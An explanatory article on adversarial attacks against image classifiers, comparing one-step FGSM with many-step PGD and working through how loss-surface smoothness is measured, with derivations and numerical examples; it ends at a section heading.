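# Loss-surface smoothness and one-step attacks on adversarially trained networks

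## What are one-step and many-step attacks, and what is the loss surface?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and output a score for each possible label. Most attacks on them follow the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. A one-step attack computes this gradient once and changes every pixel accordingly. A many-step attack changes the pixels a little, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats.

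How much the extra steps help depends on the shape of the loss around the input. The first gradient already points to about the worst change available if the loss is nearly linear there, but it can be a poor guide if the loss curves. So a network that holds up well against a one-step attack may have few adversarial examples left near its inputs, or it may still have them but the gradient no longer leads to them.

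### The perturbation radius and the one-step attack

An attacker who could change an image without limit would always succeed, so researchers fix a limit in advance. Under the usual one, the max-norm limit, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a perturbation radius ε (epsilon). For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common radius is 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 3% of the range. The attacks here are mostly white-box attacks, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines as attacks where the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only feed in inputs and read the outputs.

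*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the score is the dot product of a weight vector w and the input x, adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. Under the max-norm limit, the score increases most when each entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight. For an input with n entries and an average weight magnitude of m, the increase is εmn, so it grows with n even though the limit on each entry stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so changing each by 8/255 in this way shifts a linear score by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

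Goodfellow and colleagues then treated a deep network as if it were linear near the input. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. This step is optimal for a linear function inside a box, whose maximum always lies at a corner. FGSM therefore finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a deep network.

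### Many steps, random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, applies the same move repeatedly with a smaller step size α. In the form that Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image. (The "descent" in the name is a leftover of convention. The attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.)

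Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), with ε = 0.03, and the gradient of the loss at x is (0.8, −0.1, 2.0). The gradient's signs are (+, −, +), so FGSM moves x to (0.53, 0.17, 1.01) and then clips the last pixel to 1.00. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 2.0 × 0.02 = 0.067.

PGD starts from the same image, with α = 0.02, and its first update lands on (0.52, 0.18, 1.00). It then computes the gradient again at this new point. If that gradient is (0.6, 0.4, 1.5), the second pixel's sign has changed, and the next update gives (0.54, 0.20, 1.02), which projection and clipping turn into (0.53, 0.20, 1.00). This result differs from FGSM's only in the second pixel, where the curvature of the loss surface changed the gradient's sign. If the signs had stayed the same, PGD would have finished at the same corner as FGSM, and the second gradient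 would have been unnecessary.

In practice, PGD usually starts at a random point inside the allowed box rather than at the image itself, which keeps it from depending on the gradient at one particular point. A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point. Durgule, for instance, evaluates networks with 20 steps of size 0.25ε and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

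Restarts also show whether the attack's success depends on a lucky starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. They granted that isolated points of much higher loss could still exist where gradient-based methods would not find them, a possibility that turns out to be important.

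### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the perturbation δ within the radius that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, it runs FGSM or PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The attack starts over on the next batch, against the slightly changed network.

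Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at the attacked image, even though the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees that this gradient gives a valid direction for the outer problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds an exact inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They justify using the gradient anyway on empirical grounds, since the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

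Adversarial training with a many-step attack is slow because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the steps must run one after another, since each begins where the last ended. An N-step attack therefore adds N forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) estimates that PGD training takes roughly N times as much computation as standard training, while an epoch (one run through the data) of FGSM training takes about as much as two ordinary epochs. With the same general speed-ups applied to both, the paper's seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took 68.8 minutes and its one-step training about 12. The extra time is tolerable on a small dataset, but on a large one it determines whether a laboratory can run the experiment, which is why one-step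 training remains appealing despite a poor record.

### Two loss surfaces, one vocabulary

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on both the weights θ and the input x, so it has two surfaces. The input loss surface is the loss as a function of the image, with the weights fixed, and an attacker climbs it to increase the loss. The weight loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed, and training descends it to reduce the loss. Researchers call both surfaces "flat", "sharp" and "smooth", often without saying which they mean. "Adversarial perturbation" and "perturbation radius" can also refer to changes in either the input or the weights. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), a paper on a training method that seeks flat minima, uses both terms for changes in the weights.

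Flatness in the weights matters because it is linked to generalisation, which is how well training results carry over to new data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports an adversarially trained network that, after 200 epochs, resisted attacks on 84% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of test images. The weight surface became sharper as this gap opened. Stutz, Hein and Schiele also found in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) that flatter weight surfaces were associated with better robustness on new data.

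The weight surface and the input surface need not flatten together. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, proved that stronger adversarial training sharpens the weight surface of a simple linear classifier, and saw the same pattern in experiments with ResNet18, a standard image network. They also state that adversarial training flattens the input surface, as does the weight-perturbation paper. Both papers treat this flattening as a consequence of the training objective, but the flatness they measure is that of the weight surface. The claim about the input surface is plausible but needs separate evidence.

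From here on, "loss surface" means the input loss surface unless the sentence mentions the weights. "Flat" and "smooth" also mean different things for this surface. A steep plane is perfectly smooth, so one gradient step raises the loss as well as a hundred would, but the resulting loss may still be very high. On a flat surface, an attacker can raise the loss only a little.

### Robust accuracy and what can distort it

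Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step attack, that scored 87.3% on clean images. At a radius of 8/255 it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. FGSM, which takes one step, therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the test images.

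Gradient masking occurs when gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes this, for example by passing the image through an operation that has no usable derivative. Many others use the two terms interchangeably. Athalye et al. examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks built to get around this effect broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

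Masking can also arise by accident during training. In catastrophic overfitting, a network undergoing one-step adversarial training suddenly loses its resistance to many-step attacks. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Someone testing only with the one-step attack used in training would therefore think the network was becoming more robust. Wong and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, trained one such network that correctly classified 85.18% of clean test images and 0.00% of those attacked with PGD.

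AutoAttack is the field's usual safeguard against this kind of mistake. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it from four attacks with fixed settings, so that no one can weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
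- APGD-DLR, the same method with a different loss, one that does not change when a network scales up its output scores. It aims at nine specific wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. Of the four, Square Attack tests most directly for gradient masking. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search that alters square patches at random positions, using only the network's output scores. Because it never computes a gradient, a misleading one cannot affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A CIFAR-10 network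 from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so the earlier many-step figures for that kind of training were only slightly too high.

### How the question arose

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, using an optimisation method too slow for routine training. FGSM was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a mixture of clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks behave almost linearly.

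*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges that reading. It traced how a network's output changes along straight lines through the input space. For many networks, the output surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases. An image and its FGSM version generally lay on different pieces, with more creases along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding rules out the strict version, but counting creases does not show how sharply the surface turns at each one, and a path over many shallow creases can still be close to straight.

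Iterative versions of FGSM defeated networks trained on one-step examples. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large radii gave no resistance to PGD, though at smaller radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD. Their own many-step training survived the attacks that broke most rival defences, and it became the norm. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it the de facto standard and attributes continued work on one-step alternatives to the amount of computation it needs. Some of these alternatives add a penalty to keep the loss surface locally linear.

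## When is one gradient step as good as many?

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the input within the perturbation radius. If the loss is linear there, no attack within that radius can raise it more than FGSM does. If it is only roughly linear, the size of its deviation from linearity limits how much more a many-step attack can raise it. This limit does not extend to misclassification, because an attack can maximize the loss within the radius and still miss an input there that the network mislabels.

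### The exactly linear case

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x, with the weights and the label fixed, and g for its gradient at x. If the loss is exactly linear inside the allowed box, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose the pixels one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. Making this choice for every pixel gives

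$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The maximising perturbation is the FGSM step, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, derives FGSM in this way. A second step would compute the same gradient and stay at the same corner of the box.

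*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The L1 norm is the dual of the max norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so an attacker limited in Euclidean length does best by moving along the gradient instead of its signs.

FGSM is also optimal for a nonlinear loss if each entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the box, because the loss then rises towards the same corner even if its slope varies. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression, whose loss is curved but whose gradient is always a multiple of the weight vector. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this fact to remove the inner maximisation from adversarial training. For a linear model, the worst case subtracts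 ε times the L1 norm of the weights from the margin by which the model gets an example right, and many-step PGD reduces to FGSM.

### The linearisation error and what one step can lose

In a deep network the signs do change, so the useful quantity is the distance between the real loss and its linear forecast. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define it as the largest such distance anywhere in the box:

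$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\, \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - g\cdot\delta \,\big|$$

This is the linearisation error, γ (gamma). Computing it is itself a maximisation over the box, so researchers estimate it with a gradient search.

Let δ* be the perturbation that truly maximises the loss, and δ_F the FGSM perturbation. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell(x+\delta^*) &\le \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta^* + \gamma \\
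&\le \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta_F + \gamma \\
&\le \ell(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma
\end{aligned}$$

The top line follows from the definition of γ, since the real loss at δ* exceeds the linear forecast by at most γ. The middle line holds because δ_F maximises g·δ over the box, so replacing δ* with δ_F cannot lower the forecast. The bottom line follows from the definition of γ again, since the forecast at δ_F exceeds the real loss by at most γ.

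FGSM's loss is therefore within 2γ of the true maximum. PGD also stays inside the box, so its loss cannot exceed that maximum, and on that image it can exceed FGSM's loss by at most 2γ, however many steps or restarts it uses.

The factor of two cannot be improved in general. Suppose there is a single pixel, with ε = 1 and a loss of 1 + 0.1δ − δ³. The gradient at zero is 0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.1. At δ = −1 the loss is 1.9, so the shortfall is 1.8. Here γ is 1, and the bound allows a shortfall of 2. A convex loss, which curves only upwards, never falls below its linear forecast, so the last step of the derivation adds no error and the shortfall is at most γ.

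In practice the shortfall can be small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training at radius 8/255. Until the training collapsed, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times that under FGSM. The gap in accuracy was still over three percentage points just before the collapse, when test accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD.

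### From attack quality to robustness

The 2γ bound compares two attacks. It does not limit the damage that either can do, because the size of the gradient cancels out of the derivation. Proposition 4.1 of Qin and colleagues deals with the damage. For every δ in the box,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

To prove it, add and subtract g·δ inside the left-hand side. The change in loss is then g·δ plus the linearisation error at δ, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Since |g·δ| is at most ε‖g‖₁, the loss anywhere in the box is at most

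$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

When γ is low, FGSM gives a reliable estimate of the worst-case loss, but the network is robust only if the clean loss and the gradient term ε‖g‖₁ are also low. For example, if γ is zero and ε‖g‖₁ is 5, the 2γ bound guarantees that FGSM is an optimal attack, but Proposition 4.1 still allows that attack to raise the loss by 5.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. When it is below log 2, or about 0.693, the true class has more than half the probability, so the network predicts it. If the ceiling on the loss were below 0.693, no perturbation in the box could change the label. This would prove robustness if γ were known exactly, but a gradient search can miss the point of greatest error and so underestimate γ.

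Cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, which also links the gradient term to γ. At the corner opposite FGSM's, the loss is at most ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖₁ + γ. Since it is also at least zero, ε‖g‖₁ is at most ℓ(x) + γ, and substituting this into the ceiling gives 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. For a network that assigns the true class a probability of 95%, the clean loss is about 0.05, so any γ below about 0.29 rules out a change of label within the box. Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a quadratic approximation, in which the gradient term shrinks roughly with the square root of γ. They argue from this that penalizing γ during training can be enough by itself.

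### How the error grows with the radius

To see how γ depends on ε, suppose the loss is exactly quadratic around the input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The linearisation error at δ is the size of the last term. If δ = εu, where every entry of u lies between −1 and 1, the last term becomes ε² times ½uᵀHu, and the u that maximises its size does not depend on ε. So γ grows with the square of the radius ε, while the gain the gradient predicts, ε‖g‖₁, grows only linearly.

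Suppose that at radius 4/255 the predicted gain is 0.8 and γ is 0.1:

| Radius | Predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁ | γ | Largest possible shortfall, 2γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 16/255 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

At a radius of 16/255, the possible shortfall is as large as the predicted gain, so the bound no longer gives any assurance that FGSM is a good attack. The bound can therefore justify a one-step attack at a small radius but not at a large one, even on the same loss surface.

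The error also depends on the number of pixels. If the curvature is at most β in every direction, the error is at most β/2 times the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. An FGSM perturbation that changes all d entries by ε has a squared length of dε², which is about 3 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use this dependence on length to explain why a random start helps one-step training. With the recommended step size, a random start shortens the average perturbation by about as much as cutting the radius from 8/255 to 7/255. Under a quadratic loss, this removes roughly a fifth of the error.

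Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These units create the creases in the output surface. Between creases the second derivatives of the scores are zero, so the Hessian at a single point can contain no information about the bending. A quadratic still approximates the surface reasonably well when a perturbation crosses many small creases. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, shorter perturbations also gave smaller linearisation errors for ReLU networks. With a single sharp crease, by contrast, the error is zero up to the crease and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it.

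If the loss curves upwards along the FGSM direction, it rises by more than the gradient predicts, but if it curves downwards, a full step can overshoot the peak. Suppose the loss at first rises by 0.2 per 1/255 of step size, and this slope falls by 0.04 with each further 1/255. The loss peaks at 5/255, where it has risen by 0.50. A full step of 8/255 gains only 0.32, and one of 10/255 gains nothing. *SORA* derives the best step size from this quadratic model and uses it to shorten the training attack when the surface bends. It also describes a network that was trained with FGSM at a fixed radius until it collapsed. The network's accuracy under FGSM fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, which could not happen if the loss rose steadily along the FGSM direction.

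### Small gradients, small curvature and robustness

People often run three properties together: a small gradient, a small curvature, and robustness. Each can occur without the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues give an example of low curvature without robustness. Their logistic regression model separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at a radius of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, raised this to 99%. The model's score has no curvature, so PGD could not have done better than FGSM, but the score changed so steeply with the input that the model had almost no robustness.

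A small gradient does not guarantee that one step is as good as many either. If the input lies at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss surface, the gradient is zero and FGSM does not move the input, yet the loss climbs steeply a short distance away in any direction. Training can produce such valleys. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that defences which minimise the gradient's L1 norm only at the training points create sharp curvature near those points, which makes the linear approximation nearly meaningless.

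Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, put gradient and curvature into one formula. They model the loss as a quadratic and ask how far, in Euclidean length, an attacker must move to raise it by an amount c, which is the rise needed to change the label. If ν is the largest upward curvature in any direction, the distance is at least

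$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right)$$

The formula is exact when the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the distance is 1 if there is no curvature and 0.5 if ν = 4. If the gradient is ten times smaller, the distance grows to 10 with no curvature, but only to 0.68 with ν = 4. A defender who shrinks the gradient without reducing the curvature therefore gains little real robustness, but makes FGSM look much weaker because it relies on the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

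Scale can also make a network look smoother than it is. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the gradient, the Hessian and γ ten times larger, but FGSM still picks the same corner. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, point out that robust networks tend to have small gradients, and so tend to have small Hessians even if they are no closer to linear. They divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient to measure how much a function bends separately from how steep it is. For the same reason, a γ of 0.1 is negligible when the predicted gain is 2 but serious when it is 0.05.

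A network can even be robust on a rough surface. If the loss is flat except for fine ripples no higher than 0.05, its gradient may be large and the linear forecast badly wrong, so γ is high, but no attack can raise the loss by more than 0.05. A high γ therefore means that FGSM may be far from the worst case, but not that the worst case is bad. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a rise in linearisation error after a defence is added as a sign of gradient masking, because an irregular surface may stop one-step attacks without making the network more robust.

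### When the highest loss has the right label

So far we have measured the attacker's success by the loss, but robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label is correct. With two classes, the network is wrong exactly when cross-entropy exceeds log 2, so the two measures agree. They can disagree when there are more classes, even for a very simple classifier.

Consider an input with two features, a and b, both zero at the start. The attacker may set each to anything between −1 and 1. The classifier has three classes and computes a logit for each, the raw score that it then converts into a probability. Measured relative to the true class, whose logit is fixed at 0, the two wrong classes have the logits

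$$z_1 = -3.1 + 3a - 0.2b, \qquad z_2 = -1.5 + b$$

The classifier makes a mistake if z₁ or z₂ exceeds 0. Both are exactly linear, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^{z₁} + e^{z₂}).

At the origin, the gradient of the loss is about 0.11 for a and 0.17 for b. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). They stay positive along the way, so PGD from the origin also ends at (1, 1).

| Input (a, b) | z₁ | z₂ | Loss | Probability of true class | Predicted class |
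|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3.1 | −1.5 | 0.24 | 0.79 | true class |
| (1, 1) | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.43 | true class |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.78 | 0.46 | class 1 |

FGSM and PGD both find (1, 1), the point with the highest cross-entropy in the box. The classifier still labels that point correctly, but it wrongly chooses class 1 at (1, −1), where the loss is lower. This is possible because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. At (1, 1) the two wrong classes together have a large share of the probability, but neither has more than the true class. At (1, −1) class 2 has almost none, and class 1 has more than the true class.

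With three classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees that the predicted label is correct, and a loss above log 3 (about 1.10) guarantees that it is wrong. The losses at both corners fall between these values, so they do not determine whether the label is correct. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this range is much wider, from 0.69 to 2.30.

Random restarts help only somewhat. If PGD takes small steps, it reaches (1, −1) from about 8.5% of the starting points in the box, so ten restarts would find the error about 59% of the time. The tester must also check the label after each restart, because keeping only the result with the highest loss would keep (1, 1) and discard the adversarial example.

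Another common choice is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true one. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and unlike that of cross-entropy, its maximum over the box is in the right place, at (1, −1). But at the origin, class 2 has the highest wrong logit, which depends only on b, so the gradient leads both attacks to (0, 1). They stay there, with the label unchanged.

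Attacking each wrong class separately solves the problem. The gradient of z₁ is (3, −0.2), so a single signed step goes to (1, −1). Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, prove that for linear classifiers this always finds the best attack if the attacker makes at least one run per wrong class. They also tested ordinary PGD over a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers and two restarts each. It found a misclassified point in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was within reach, as in the example here.

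Qin and colleagues found a similar gap in a deep network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 55.26% under an attack on the margin loss and 49.79% under an attack on each wrong class in turn. They suggest that drops like this may point to some gradient obfuscation in standard adversarial training. But the three-class example loses accuracy in the same way with exactly linear logits, so there may be another explanation. The class-by-class attack also makes more runs, which could account for part of the difference. Comparing FGSM with PGD on cross-entropy would not separate these explanations. It could also miss the extra adversarial examples that the class-by-class attack finds, because FGSM and PGD can both end at the same correctly classified corner.

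## How is the smoothness of a loss surface measured?

Whether one gradient step is enough depends on the worst point in a box with thousands of dimensions. No one can search such a box completely, so researchers estimate smoothness from a limited number of loss values and gradients. All the usual estimates can miss a better attack, as a function of one variable can show.

Suppose the attacker picks a number t between −1 and 1, the clean input is at t = 0, and the loss is

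$$L(t) = -0.2\,t + 3\max(0,\; t - 0.3)$$

The loss slopes gently downwards until t = 0.3 and then climbs with a slope of 2.8. It is 0.2 at t = −1 and 1.9 at t = 1. An attacker who follows the gradient at the input moves towards t = −1, but the worst perturbation is at t = 1. The loss dips slightly below zero, which cross-entropy cannot do, but adding a constant would fix this without changing its shape.

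### Searching for the linearisation error

The linear forecast for this function is −0.2t, so the linearisation error at t is 3 max(0, t − 0.3). The error is largest at t = 1, so γ = 2.1. This true value of γ clearly indicates that FGSM may be far from the worst case.

For a network, Qin and colleagues search for the point of greatest error with 50 steps of gradient ascent, using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients. Their step size is 0.1. If that is on the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the radius, one full step is larger than the range of about 0.063 that a pixel may cover at a radius of 8/255, so the search starts by jumping between the edges of that range. The search requires 51 gradients per image, one at the input and one for each step, which is about as many as a 50-step attack.

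Apart from its sign, the gradient of the error at a perturbation δ is

$$\nabla \ell(x+\delta) - \nabla \ell(x)$$

This expression is zero at the input itself, so the search has to start somewhere else. Qin and colleagues' training algorithm draws the starting point uniformly from the box. But the expression is also zero wherever the loss has the same slope as at the input, which in the one-variable example is everywhere below t = 0.3. A search that starts there never moves. The stretch from 0.3 to 1 makes up 35% of the interval, so a single search has a 35% chance of finding γ = 2.1. Otherwise it returns an error of zero, as it would for a perfectly linear surface.

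PGD with a random start finds the maximum from the same 35% of starting points. Gradient masking can corrupt an estimate of γ in this way because the search relies on the same gradients as the attack. Both can fail together, and the low γ then looks like independent confirmation that the attack was good enough. Restarting the search from ten random points would find the true γ about 98.7% of the time.

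A high estimate proves that the surface bends, but the surface may also bend when the estimate is low. Averaging over images also hides how much γ varies between them. A mean γ of 1 could come from a value of 1 on every image, or from 10 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. In the second case, FGSM would be optimal on nine images out of ten.

### Comparing gradients at random points

Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoid the search altogether. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point η in the box:

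$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box and is close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. Two random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Real networks cover almost this whole range. When one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks collapsed during one-step training, its alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The measure also takes little compute, since k random points need only k + 1 gradients per image.

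In one dimension, two gradients have a cosine of 1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ. In the example, the slope at a random point has the same sign as the slope at the input with probability 0.65, so the mean alignment is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. This mean is a much more reliable warning than a single search for γ.

However, cosine similarity weights pixels differently from FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose that 100 of an image's 3,072 gradient entries are 1 and the rest are 0.01. If all the small entries change sign, the cosine between the old and new gradients is still 0.994, but FGSM would move 97% of the pixels in the opposite direction. Those pixels account for 23% of the predicted increase in loss. The cosine can also be low when the FGSM step is unchanged. The gradients (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) have a cosine of only 0.02, but FGSM would take the same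 step from either point because their signs match.

Alignment is a cosine, so it ignores the length of the gradients and cannot distinguish a gentle slope from a steep one. Ignoring length is useful for judging one-step attacks, but it means a high alignment gives no information about robustness.

### Curvature from the Hessian

The eigenvalues of the input Hessian give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, define the smoothness of a model by the largest eigenvalue anywhere in the data distribution:

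$$\overline{\sigma} = \sup_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\, \ell(x,y)\big)$$

A higher value means a less smooth model. They argue that smoothness protects a model against attackers who query it directly but makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples built on another model. Under this definition, a single unusual image can determine the value for the whole model. The definition also leaves out negative eigenvalues, which correspond to downward curvature, even though downward curvature makes FGSM overshoot the peak.

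The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion. Researchers therefore avoid building the matrix and work with its product with a chosen vector z, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate from two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

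Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by H turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature and gives the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. Each multiplication requires one new gradient. Computing all the eigenvalues for one CIFAR-10 image takes up to 3,072 multiplications. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for 100 test images and found that only a few eigenvalues were large. They also used a summary that takes less computation, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which they estimated by averaging the squared length of Hz over 100 random vectors z.

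The finite-difference estimate of curvature depends heavily on the distance h. In the one-variable example, the second derivative at the input is zero, so the true Hessian shows no curvature. A finite difference towards t = 1 also gives zero until h passes 0.3. After that it gives 3/h, so the estimate is 6 at h = 0.5 and 3 at h = 1. Towards t = −1, where FGSM goes, it is zero for every h. A vector z of length 1 needs an h of about 1.74 to reach as far as FGSM does at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

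The result also depends on the choice of z. The gradient is a convenient choice, but it doesn't always match the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average cosine between the two was 0.43 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples. A test along the gradient alone could therefore miss much of the curvature in the ordinary network but little of it in the fine-tuned one.

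### ReLU networks and the scale of the logits

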